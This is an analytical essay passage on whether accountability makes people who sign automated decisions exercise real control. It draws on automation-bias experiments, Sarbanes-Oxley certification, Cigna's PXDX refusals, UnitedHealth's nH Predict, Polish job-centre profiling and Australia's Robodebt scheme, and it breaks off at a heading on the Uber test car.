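A regulator that questions named managers assumes that they will act differently because they expect the questions. Experiments, mostly on students, give fair support to the claim that accountability makes people more careful. A loan reviewer, for example, might open an applicant's second payslip before signing. The evidence that accountability also improves decisions is mixed, and the effect depends a good deal on who asks the questions and what they ask about. A careful reviewer can still get the answer wrong, or spend so long on one file that the next ten get no attention.

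### Errors in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiments come from aviation. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes the basic task. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that, unlike the other instruments, the aid could be wrong.

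In six of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce something. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, while those without it missed 0.18. In another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. If accountability had frightened them into ignoring the aid, they would have made fewer of these errors but probably done worse overall.

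Nobody in that experiment was accountable, but Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Some students expected to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their responses. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who did not have to justify anything. Students who were accountable only for their speed or for how well they tracked the target did not make fewer errors. People seem to pay attention to what they expect to be asked about. A lender that checks only how many files each reviewer completes is holding its reviewers accountable for speed, so it shouldn't expect them to catch more of the model's mistakes.

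In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only one other published study of accountability among people supervising automation. In that study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. This result is encouraging, but each of the four conditions had only about 13 students.

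The result with professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, pilots who said they felt accountable had made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* likewise links feeling accountable with more checking and fewer errors, in both students and commercial pilots. But pilots who check everything may well describe themselves as accountable afterwards, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Making pilots accountable to an experimenter may also have had little effect because they already feel answerable to their airline and passengers. The same may be true of an experienced head of lending.

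Wilkins also studied people working alongside an automated agent instead of supervising it. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with the agent, and he told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. That half shared a significantly different amount from the others, and both their own scores and the agent's changed, but the combined score did not change significantly. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, probably describes the same experiment. It reports that the accountable players shared more, took longer and scored worse individually.

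The comparison is also flawed because Wilkins told the other half of the players that he was not collecting any data, which may have made them try less hard than usual. When he asked players how prepared they were to justify their decisions, the accountable group did not differ significantly from the rest.

### Who is asking, and when

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider psychological research in 1999. They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock stressed how restrictive these conditions are, saying that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment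 and choice."

Each condition removes an easier way to cope. People who know what the audience wants to hear can say that and stop thinking, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who have already committed themselves can look for arguments that they were right. They have reason to imagine what a critic might say and test their own view against it only when neither option is available.

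In *The social context of accountability*, an experiment in which 191 people rated employees' performance, accountable raters who knew what the supervisor thought rated less accurately. A similar effect appeared outside the student laboratory in *Do the Right Thing*, where staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to.

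Ruth Hanley is in a worse position than the students. She meets her risk committee every month and knows roughly what its members think. If they have spent a year complaining about bad loans, she knows they will forgive her for wrongly declining a nurse sooner than for approving a loan that defaults. She may also have recommended the model. If so, when complaints about second salaries come in, the committee will in effect be asking her to justify an earlier choice, and Tetlock would expect her to defend it.

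### Answering for the process or for the result

People accountable for a process must explain how they made a decision, while people accountable for outcomes only have to get good results. Most researchers have preferred process accountability, because in laboratory studies people under pressure to deliver results tended to think less carefully and to stick with failing projects. However, those studies usually lasted a single session and used tasks for which the experimenters already knew the right method.

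A much longer experiment found the opposite. It was part of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean long-range missile test. The organisers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other forecasters found the participant's written reasons.

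The organisers scored each group's average forecast on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Forecasters accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, those accountable for process 0.33, and those accountable for both 0.30. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was statistically clear but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. A group with no accountability scored 0.41. That comparison is less reliable because these forecasters joined by a different route and received no training, although a separate test suggested that training made little difference. Process accountability did, however, have the advantage of producing explanations that helped other people forecast better.

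Forecasters learned the right answers over the months, but the lender often doesn't. If it declines the nurse, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. Hanley therefore has few true outcomes to answer for, and mostly substitutes such as the auditors' rechecks and the pattern of complaints. Peter Lindley, who answers for automatic approvals, will eventually see who paid. A committee can reasonably judge Lindley mainly on results and question Hanley more closely about her methods.

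A single loan can go bad because the borrower fell ill, and it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for that. Such bad luck largely cancels out over the 30,800 loans the model approves in a month. But a recession affects every borrower at once, so the committee should compare Lindley's results with those of other lenders before it judges him.

### Executives who sign the accounts

The closest thing to a field test with executives comes from American accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. These executives did not write the thousands of entries behind the figures, just as Hanley did not write the model.

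If signing company accounts made executives more careful, the accounts should have improved. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers did less to inflate reported profits through accounting judgements, such as how much to set aside for bad debts. But they did more to inflate them through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The accounts may have become more accurate while some business decisions became worse.

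Even the improvement cannot be credited to the signature alone, because the same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and made companies test their financial controls. Auditors also had their own reasons to be strict, since Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had just collapsed.

A cleaner test came shortly before the Act, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear to their recent accounts. Most of the Act's other changes had not yet taken effect. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no sign that investors valued the oath. Beverly Hirtle found that the share prices of 42 bank holding companies did rise when their executives certified. Perhaps investors learn more from an oath about a bank, because its loans are hard to judge from outside. Share prices reflect what investors believed, and neither study could show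 whether executives had read the accounts more closely before signing. The studies therefore don't settle whether signing works, but their evidence is at least independent of the people signing, unlike the British firms' favourable opinions of their own regime.

Many executives also began asking subordinates to sign similar certificates before signing their own. This can reveal problems, since a divisional manager may know about a dubious sale. It can also spread the blame to subordinates. If Hanley had each of the five reviewers certify that the month's declines were correct, she would learn nothing more about the model.

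### The safest decision for the person who answers

Accountability has costs even when it works. A research review by Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people. Accountability has reduced cognitive biases in some cases and made them worse in others.

The obvious danger is that people follow automated advice because disagreeing with it is harder to justify. Suppose the reviewer overrules the model and approves the nurse's loan, and she then loses one of her jobs and stops paying. The file shows that the reviewer disagreed with the model, so the reviewer can be blamed for the loss. If the reviewer signs a decline that is a mistake, probably nobody will find out, so a reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame should sign almost everything the model recommends.

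Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, consider managers who may rely on an algorithm more or less depending on how they think an outside party will regard its advice. They note that anticipating such preferences can lead to worse decisions. A reviewer who wants to look useful may also overrule a good model too often, and outsiders who overestimate the reviewer's contribution may encourage this.

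Paperwork can also discourage reviewers from overriding the system. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when somebody overrides it, so disagreeing takes several minutes longer than agreeing. If the lender required a two-minute note on every file, the notes would take 20 hours a day, half of its reviewers' working time. It would do better to ask for reasons on a random sample of files, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the system.

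*Redundant systems*, a study of a routine error-checking task, found that accountability can increase both accuracy and the time people spend. If reviewers took six minutes over each file instead of four, each would finish 80 a day, and five reviewers would leave 200 of the 600 files unreviewed. The study also found that the presence of other checkers can either strengthen accountability or obscure it. A reviewer who knows that auditors will recheck some declines might take more care, or might assume that the auditors will catch any mistakes. The lender's auditors recheck only about one decline in 66, so that assumption would usually be wrong.

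### Questions for a decision owner

Most of these experiments had people act as reviewers, watching a screen and responding to one event at a time. Hanley instead reads monthly figures and decides whether to stop a model. The students also had no careers at stake and no earlier decisions to defend. The sessions were short and, as Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects last. The experiments used simple aids or game-playing agents, whereas a modern language model can also write a fluent justification for its own advice. A reviewer who has to give reasons could copy them from the model. Accountability might therefore not improve Hanley's judgement as much as it reduced the students' errors.

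The risk committee can still question her in a way that fits the evidence. At the start of the month, it can tell her that it will pick ten declined files at random and ask how she knows the model handled people like those applicants properly. She then knows before she makes her decisions that she will be questioned, but she can't prepare for particular cases. She already knows the published thresholds at which she must act, but the committee's members should not tell her whether bad loans or wrong declines worry them more.

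When the committee reviews the model, it should ask the person accountable for it to give the best case against keeping it before anyone else gives an opinion. If she chose the model herself, someone who didn't should present the figures, because she has a reason to interpret them favorably. The committee should also ask about times when she left the model running, as well as times when she stopped it. If she faces an uncomfortable hour in front of the committee after a false alarm but usually no consequences after a missed fault, she will learn to leave the model running.

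## How can the person who signs a decision have no control over it?

Ruth Hanley can answer the risk committee's questions because she sees the monthly figures and can stop the model. The five reviewers can't see those figures or stop the model, but they signed the 600 declines. To an applicant, or to a judge who sees only the file, a signature looks like proof that a person made the decision.

A reviewer can sign a decision without controlling it because they have too little time to check the file, or because the file contains too little to reveal a mistake. They may also have no real power to depart from the model's output, or may work for an employer that rewards agreement with it. Automation bias makes all of this worse, but a reviewer without it could still lack control.

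### More decisions than anyone can check

The reviewers have four minutes a file only if they never take a break. If they spend six hours a day on files, the five of them have 1,800 minutes for the 600 files the model sends them, or three minutes a file. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the payslips and compare them with the figures the model used. The reviewers can then properly check only 150 of those files a day.

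*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a general argument on this kind of mismatch. It is mainly about software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it, and a person approves it before release. In the paper's notation, G is the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. For the lender, G is 600 a day and H is 150.

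In this argument, authority over a decision means the formal right to make it take effect, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how that produced the result and how it might be wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both.

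When G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they sign. Once G exceeds H by a factor that Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, reviewers have less time for each decision than anyone would need to understand it. They then approve decisions based on signals that are quick to check, such as a green tick from the automated tests. The value of τ depends on the decisions, the reviewers and their tools. Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate it, and say they don't need to, because for any fixed H there is some G large enough to exceed the threshold.

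The paper also assumes that G can outgrow any fixed H, that every approval needs a formal human act, that authority attaches to each decision separately, that nobody owns the decisions as a batch, and that the organisation prefers speed to careful checking. The conclusion follows fairly easily from these assumptions, but the paper contains no measurements, and its code examples are illustrations rather than data from a working system.

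Five people clearly cannot check 600 files properly in the time it takes them to check 150. The stronger claim, that review stops working altogether past the threshold instead of getting gradually worse, is about how people behave and needs evidence. The lender's reviewers might check 150 files properly and sign the other 450 unread, in which case the vacuum would cover only those 450. Or three minutes might be enough to notice a missing payslip but not a subtler fault. The assumption that G can outgrow any H also fits coding agents better than loans, because a software company can start another hundred agents in an afternoon, while the lender gets only as many applications as people send.

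Still, the ratio can be much worse than the lender's four to one. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At the lender's three minutes a file, those claims would have taken her about three years of full-time work.

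### Mistakes that the file does not show

Cigna's doctors had so little to look at that more time would not have helped them much. The system, PXDX, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. Former employees said that when a claim didn't match the list, doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The letter carried a doctor's signature and said the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

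Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that it let doctors reject claims without examining them. Patients later sued in California, and according to The Hospitalist, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

The records show how fast the doctors signed, but not how many of the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, maintains that it identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. If he is right, a doctor who read every file might have changed few results. In that case, the person to question is whoever put each procedure on the list. In 2014, for example, Cigna officials added a test for nerve damage after estimating that this would lead the company to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.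 Unlike the doctors who signed the resulting refusals, those officials had the estimates and could have decided otherwise.

The lender might try to help its reviewers by adding automated checks to each file, shown as green ticks for identity, income and affordability. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes things worse. A tick is quicker to read than a payslip, so reviewers who are short of time read the ticks and eventually lose the habit of opening the documents. If the income tick comes from the software that dropped the second salary, it will be green on the nurse's file. The argument seems too general, though, because a message that the applicant had sent two payslips and the model had counted one would direct the reviewer to the mistake.

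Other mistakes, such as a pattern of discrimination, don't show in any single file. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems' recommendations equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Those who used the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

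The experiment could not reproduce the pressures of a real job, but its participants resembled the lender's reviewers much more than the students in the cockpit experiments did. One likely reason for the result is that a recommendation to reject one woman looks like any other rejection. The discrimination appears only when somebody compares many decisions about men and women, so a reviewer with 12 minutes for each file would have the same difficulty as one with three.

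Reviewers also rarely hear about their mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal, so a doctor who signed 1,000 bad refusals might see about 50 of them challenged.

### Knowing the patient and deciding the case

An employee may spot the mistake and be unable to correct it. At the lender, a reviewer might see both of the nurse's payslips, but the income rule allows only one to count.

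NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages care after a hospital stay for people with private plans under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how NaviHealth divides the work. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physiotherapists, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve further care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it. UnitedHealth says that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that the coordinators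 use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay.

Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, published a different account in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that in 2021 physicians ended payment for some patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including people who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Former case managers said most of their requests for longer stays failed, which is hard to reconcile with a general power to approve care. NaviHealth said it was unaware of the complaints about antibiotics or unread notes, and that it trains its physicians to read all of a patient's documents.

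If the former employees are right, the people who knew the patients could not prevent a refusal, and the physician who could prevent one had not read the information those people had. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of a vacuum even if everyone had enough time, because the company had given one group the knowledge and another the authority.

Even if the company's reply is true, it may not settle who is in control. Physicians could make every refusal while the tool influenced which cases reached them and when. A patient reviewed on day 17 might lose cover that nobody would otherwise have questioned until day 25. Measuring this effect would require comparing similar patients with different review dates.

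### Rewards for agreeing

Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth's case managers were also supposed to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The company calculated this across all of a manager's patients. Under the 1% target, if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. A manager who wanted another week for one of them would have to cut six days from the projected stays of the other nine.

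For a very large group of patients, an accurate prediction might come within 1% of the total, because long and short stays would balance out. One manager had only 27 patients on her list, so one case of pneumonia could make her miss the target. NaviHealth said that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures of performance, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. But Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that supervisors held her to it personally and the company fired her partly for missing it. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork. Even as one measure among several, the target gave case managers a reason to agree with the tool even when it was wrong about a patient.

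Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that a federal judge found most of their claims barred by federal law but let two contract claims continue. Those two claims depend on the company's promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

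In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). The company must also identify the members of its internal AI Review Board, but it does not have to hand over the source code of the nH Predict tool. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In May, the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the patients can sue as a class (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 17 August, the plaintiffs opposed a late change to the company's defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). As of that date, no court had decided whether the tool replaced the physicians.

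HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 99.8%.

Polish job centres had no such target, but their clerks had other reasons to agree with the computer. From 2014 a computer system sorted unemployed people into three groups, using 24 pieces of information about each person, and the group determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 33% were in the third group, to whom job centres offered little in practice. Clerks could reject the computer's result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics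 showed them overriding just under one result in 100. Most lacked time to consider the decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone questioned it later.

It seems unlikely that the clerks accepted 99 results out of 100 because they agreed with them, since 44% of local job centres said in a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work. Some clerks may have thought a useless result wasn't worth correcting. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system on different grounds, that parliament and not the government should have decided what data it used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

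### Whether human oversight protects a bad system

The Polish ministry originally intended the profiling as advice, with staff having the final say. Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that such assurances can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. The policies therefore legitimise flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge instead of fixing the system. They also make it easier to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

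Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all before the system starts, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna signed every refusal made under its PXDX system. According to a former executive, some executives questioned whether refusals made so quickly were legal, but the company's lawyers approved them. The signature let Cigna present a matching rule as a medical judgement. If states had not required a review, though, Cigna might have refused the same claims without involving a doctor.

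The UnitedHealth case is harder for Green to explain. The patients still have a lawsuit because the company promised that physicians would decide, and that promise has led a court to order the release of records on pay and discipline. A promise of human review can therefore expose a system to scrutiny as well as protect it, if someone can force the organisation to show whether it kept the promise. Green is still right to demand evidence beforehand. A private lender has no voters to consult, but its risk committee could stop the model from proposing declines until someone had shown that reviewers catch planted mistakes in the time they have.

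### Fewer cases, more reviewers or one owner

The usual remedy for overloaded reviewers is to send them only the risky cases. If the lender's reviewers spent one minute on each decline that looks clear, they could give 109 files the full 12 minutes and glance at the other 491.

But somebody has to choose the 109 files. If the model selects those where its confidence is lowest, the nurse's file may not be among them, because a model that is missing one of her salaries may have high confidence that she can't afford the loan. The lender should pick some files at random. Rechecking 20 a day would cover 440 in a month. If 300 of the month's 13,200 declines were wrong because of the missing salaries, the sample would include about ten of them, probably enough for someone to notice what they had in common. The other 491 files would still get only a one-minute glance, so the signatures on them would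 mean very little.

More staff would solve the shortage of time. Six hundred files at 12 minutes each take 120 hours, so the lender would need 20 reviewers, or 15 more than it has. Romanchuk and Bondar would say that volume will eventually outgrow any team, but a lender whose applications grow slowly could probably keep up. Reviewing low-value claims may cost too much. Muney said that reviewing each PXDX refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Before the system, Cigna had often paid such claims because a review cost more than the bill.

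But 20 reviewers would still have to apply the one-employer rule, and more colleagues would not have made the Polish clerks less afraid of their supervisors.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that training and better tools can only postpone the problem. They offer three alternatives. An organisation can limit the number of decisions to what people can check, which gives up much of the benefit of automation. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, which means accepting that some individual decisions will be wrong. Or it can openly let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's own liability, though they think the legal rules for this are largely undeveloped.

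Hanley's post is the second option. By the strict definition, she doesn't fill the vacuum for any single decline, because she can't understand 600 files a day any more than the reviewers can. She answers for what she can understand, which is how often the declines are wrong, whom the mistakes affect and how quickly she responds. That is a real form of control, but to get her loan, the nurse needs somebody with 12 minutes for her file and the power to change the result.

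The lender has enough reviewers to do both. If 5% of declined applicants appealed, the rate Cigna expected among its patients, the lender would receive 30 appeals a day. At 12 minutes each, they would fill one reviewer's six hours. The other four reviewers could properly check 120 proposed declines a day, some chosen at random and some because they were risky, and report what they found to Hanley. The remaining 480 declines would go out without a reviewer's signature, in letters that said a model had made the decision.

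In Britain and the EU, those 480 would probably count as solely automated decisions, so the lender would need a legal basis for them and the nurse would have a clear right to ask for human intervention. Applicants who never appeal would depend on the daily sample of 120 and on Hanley acting on its findings.

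## Who answered when automated decisions caused harm, and was it fair?

If a court ever examined the lender's declines, the lender's five reviewers would be the easiest people to blame, because they signed the files. Blame fell differently in two real cases. In Australia, an automated welfare scheme called Robodebt claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people, and investigators spent years working out which officials were at fault. In Arizona, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and a court convicted only the employee in the driver's seat.

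### How Robodebt produced debts

The amount of income support an Australian can receive depends on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used a computer system to compare those figures with the earnings people had reported. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains, the system divided a person's annual pay by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. It then looked for fortnights in which they had reported less. Anyone who could not disprove the difference got a demand for repayment.

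Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits for the other half. Her annual pay was A$13,000, so the system treated her as earning A$500 every fortnight. Under a simplified income test that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The department would have demanded A$2,600 from her, although she owed nothing.

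Officials had averaged income for about 30 years, but only as a last resort, after experienced staff had asked employers and the recipient for the fortnightly details. Robodebt left the recipient to find the evidence, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people.

### The proposal and the warnings

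The idea came from middle managers facing a backlog. Tax data suggested that about 260,000 people might have misreported their income in a single year, but the department had only enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. In June 2014, Jason Ryman, a director in its compliance branch, proposed that the department rely on averaged tax data instead. He wrote in his minute that the law allowed this and that only departmental policy would have to change. By December, his colleagues had a memo recording that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, so the department had an estimate of the distortion before any minister saw the plan.

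The legal warnings came from a different department, Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy manager there, wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend such debts in court. A departmental lawyer advised more cautiously in December that the debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody told Human Services about either warning before Christmas.

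That October the heads of the two departments had signed an agreement promising "a shared understanding of, and responsibility for, policy objectives and program outcomes". This wording, like many companies' AI principles, does not specify who must decide a particular question, such as whether a scheme is legal.

Social Services sent its written objections on 20 January 2015. Mark Withnell, the general manager above Ryman's branch, forwarded them to two colleagues and told them "DO NOT FORWARD". Ryman drafted a rebuttal and asked his staff, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them, Tenille Collins, replied that she didn't think so. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that Collins already had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal staff, and that Ryman had the same reservations but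 felt short of time.

At 3:38 pm on 22 January, another member of his staff sent Ryman a draft question for the department's lawyers, asking whether anything prevented the use of averaged income. Twelve minutes later he told her to hold it, because he thought they were "very safe". At 4:27 pm Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the proposal for the minister's brief. He had removed every mention of averaging and of the need to change the law. That evening Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, thanked them both for a brief that looked "much more 'punchy'".

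Social Services got a weaker version of a warning back into the draft. Golightly had complained about how forcefully the department stated its objections, and an official there cut them back.

On 20 February Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, authorised further work on the proposal. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that his brief had indicated that averaging would require new legislation. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. The version the committee saw mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle. In the meantime Withnell had told two officials at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging. The department's officials had been led to think that its legal advice no longer applied, although nobody had overruled it.

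### Who could have stopped it

Ryman could have sent his colleague's question to the lawyers. Campbell could have insisted on a legal opinion, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, could have checked that Human Services had really abandoned averaging. Morrison could have asked why a legal problem in his February brief no longer appeared in March.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments, had another chance in 2017, after press reports of false debts. It was the kind of forum Bovens had in mind, since it could question officials and publish its judgement. But it depended on those officials for the facts, and Wilson misled it. That April, it concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. Robodebt continued for more than two years, until the government's most senior legal adviser told ministers in September 2019 that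 it was unlawful.

Later ministers, including Christian Porter, Alan Tudge and Stuart Robert, also had the power to intervene. The Goulburn Post reports that the Royal Commission thought Porter should at least have asked for any legal advice his department held. The commission accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell, testified that Robert at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert maintains that he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

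### Findings, refunds and settlements

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the anti-corruption commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. An inspector then found that the head of that commission had mishandled a conflict of interest. The results of a new investigation came out in March 2026.

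| Person | Royal Commission's view, 2023 | Anti-corruption finding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal advice, and did nothing to inform Cabinet | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled the Ombudsman |
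| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee | No corrupt conduct |
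| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Withnell and Wilson had both retired, and neither will face prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could compel witnesses to answer its questions, but prosecutors can't use key admissions from those hearings in a criminal trial. The remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

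In September 2024, a separate public service inquiry into its own staff found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches and Leon for 13, although it was Leon who had pressed for the scheme to end. The number of breaches is a poor measure of fault. The inquiry could not penalise either of them because both had left the public service.

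The government paid much more than any individual did, all of it with public money. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and promised to refund it. A class action was settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

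### Where the records ran out

Investigators could reconstruct the afternoon of 22 January 2015 almost minute by minute because the officials worked by email. They had much more trouble reconstructing conversations. Golightly, who was involved in many of the important ones, died before the Royal Commission began. Investigators asked Campbell whether Golightly had ever told her that Social Services no longer thought new legislation was necessary, and she could not recall.

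The Royal Commission found that in 2017 Campbell told a PwC employee not to deliver a nearly finished written report on the scheme, and the department paid for the report anyway. When the anti-corruption investigators demanded any record of such an instruction, PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained one.

Some of the records that did exist were misleading. A checklist attached to an early draft of the budget proposal, from December 2014, was marked "yes" for whether anyone had assessed the legal risk and "no" for whether legislation was required. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had consulted a departmental lawyer about either answer, but a later reader would have seen a completed form and assumed that somebody had done the legal work.

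Emails can also show that a warning reached someone without showing what that person thought of it. The two inquiries worked from largely the same documents but disagreed about four of the six people. Their questions differed somewhat, since the second had to decide whether conduct was corrupt, and serious maladministration often falls short of that. But much of the disagreement was about what people knew or intended. A dated note from Wilson or Campbell explaining why she thought the scheme was lawful would have resolved more of it than several thousand emails did.

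### The Uber test car

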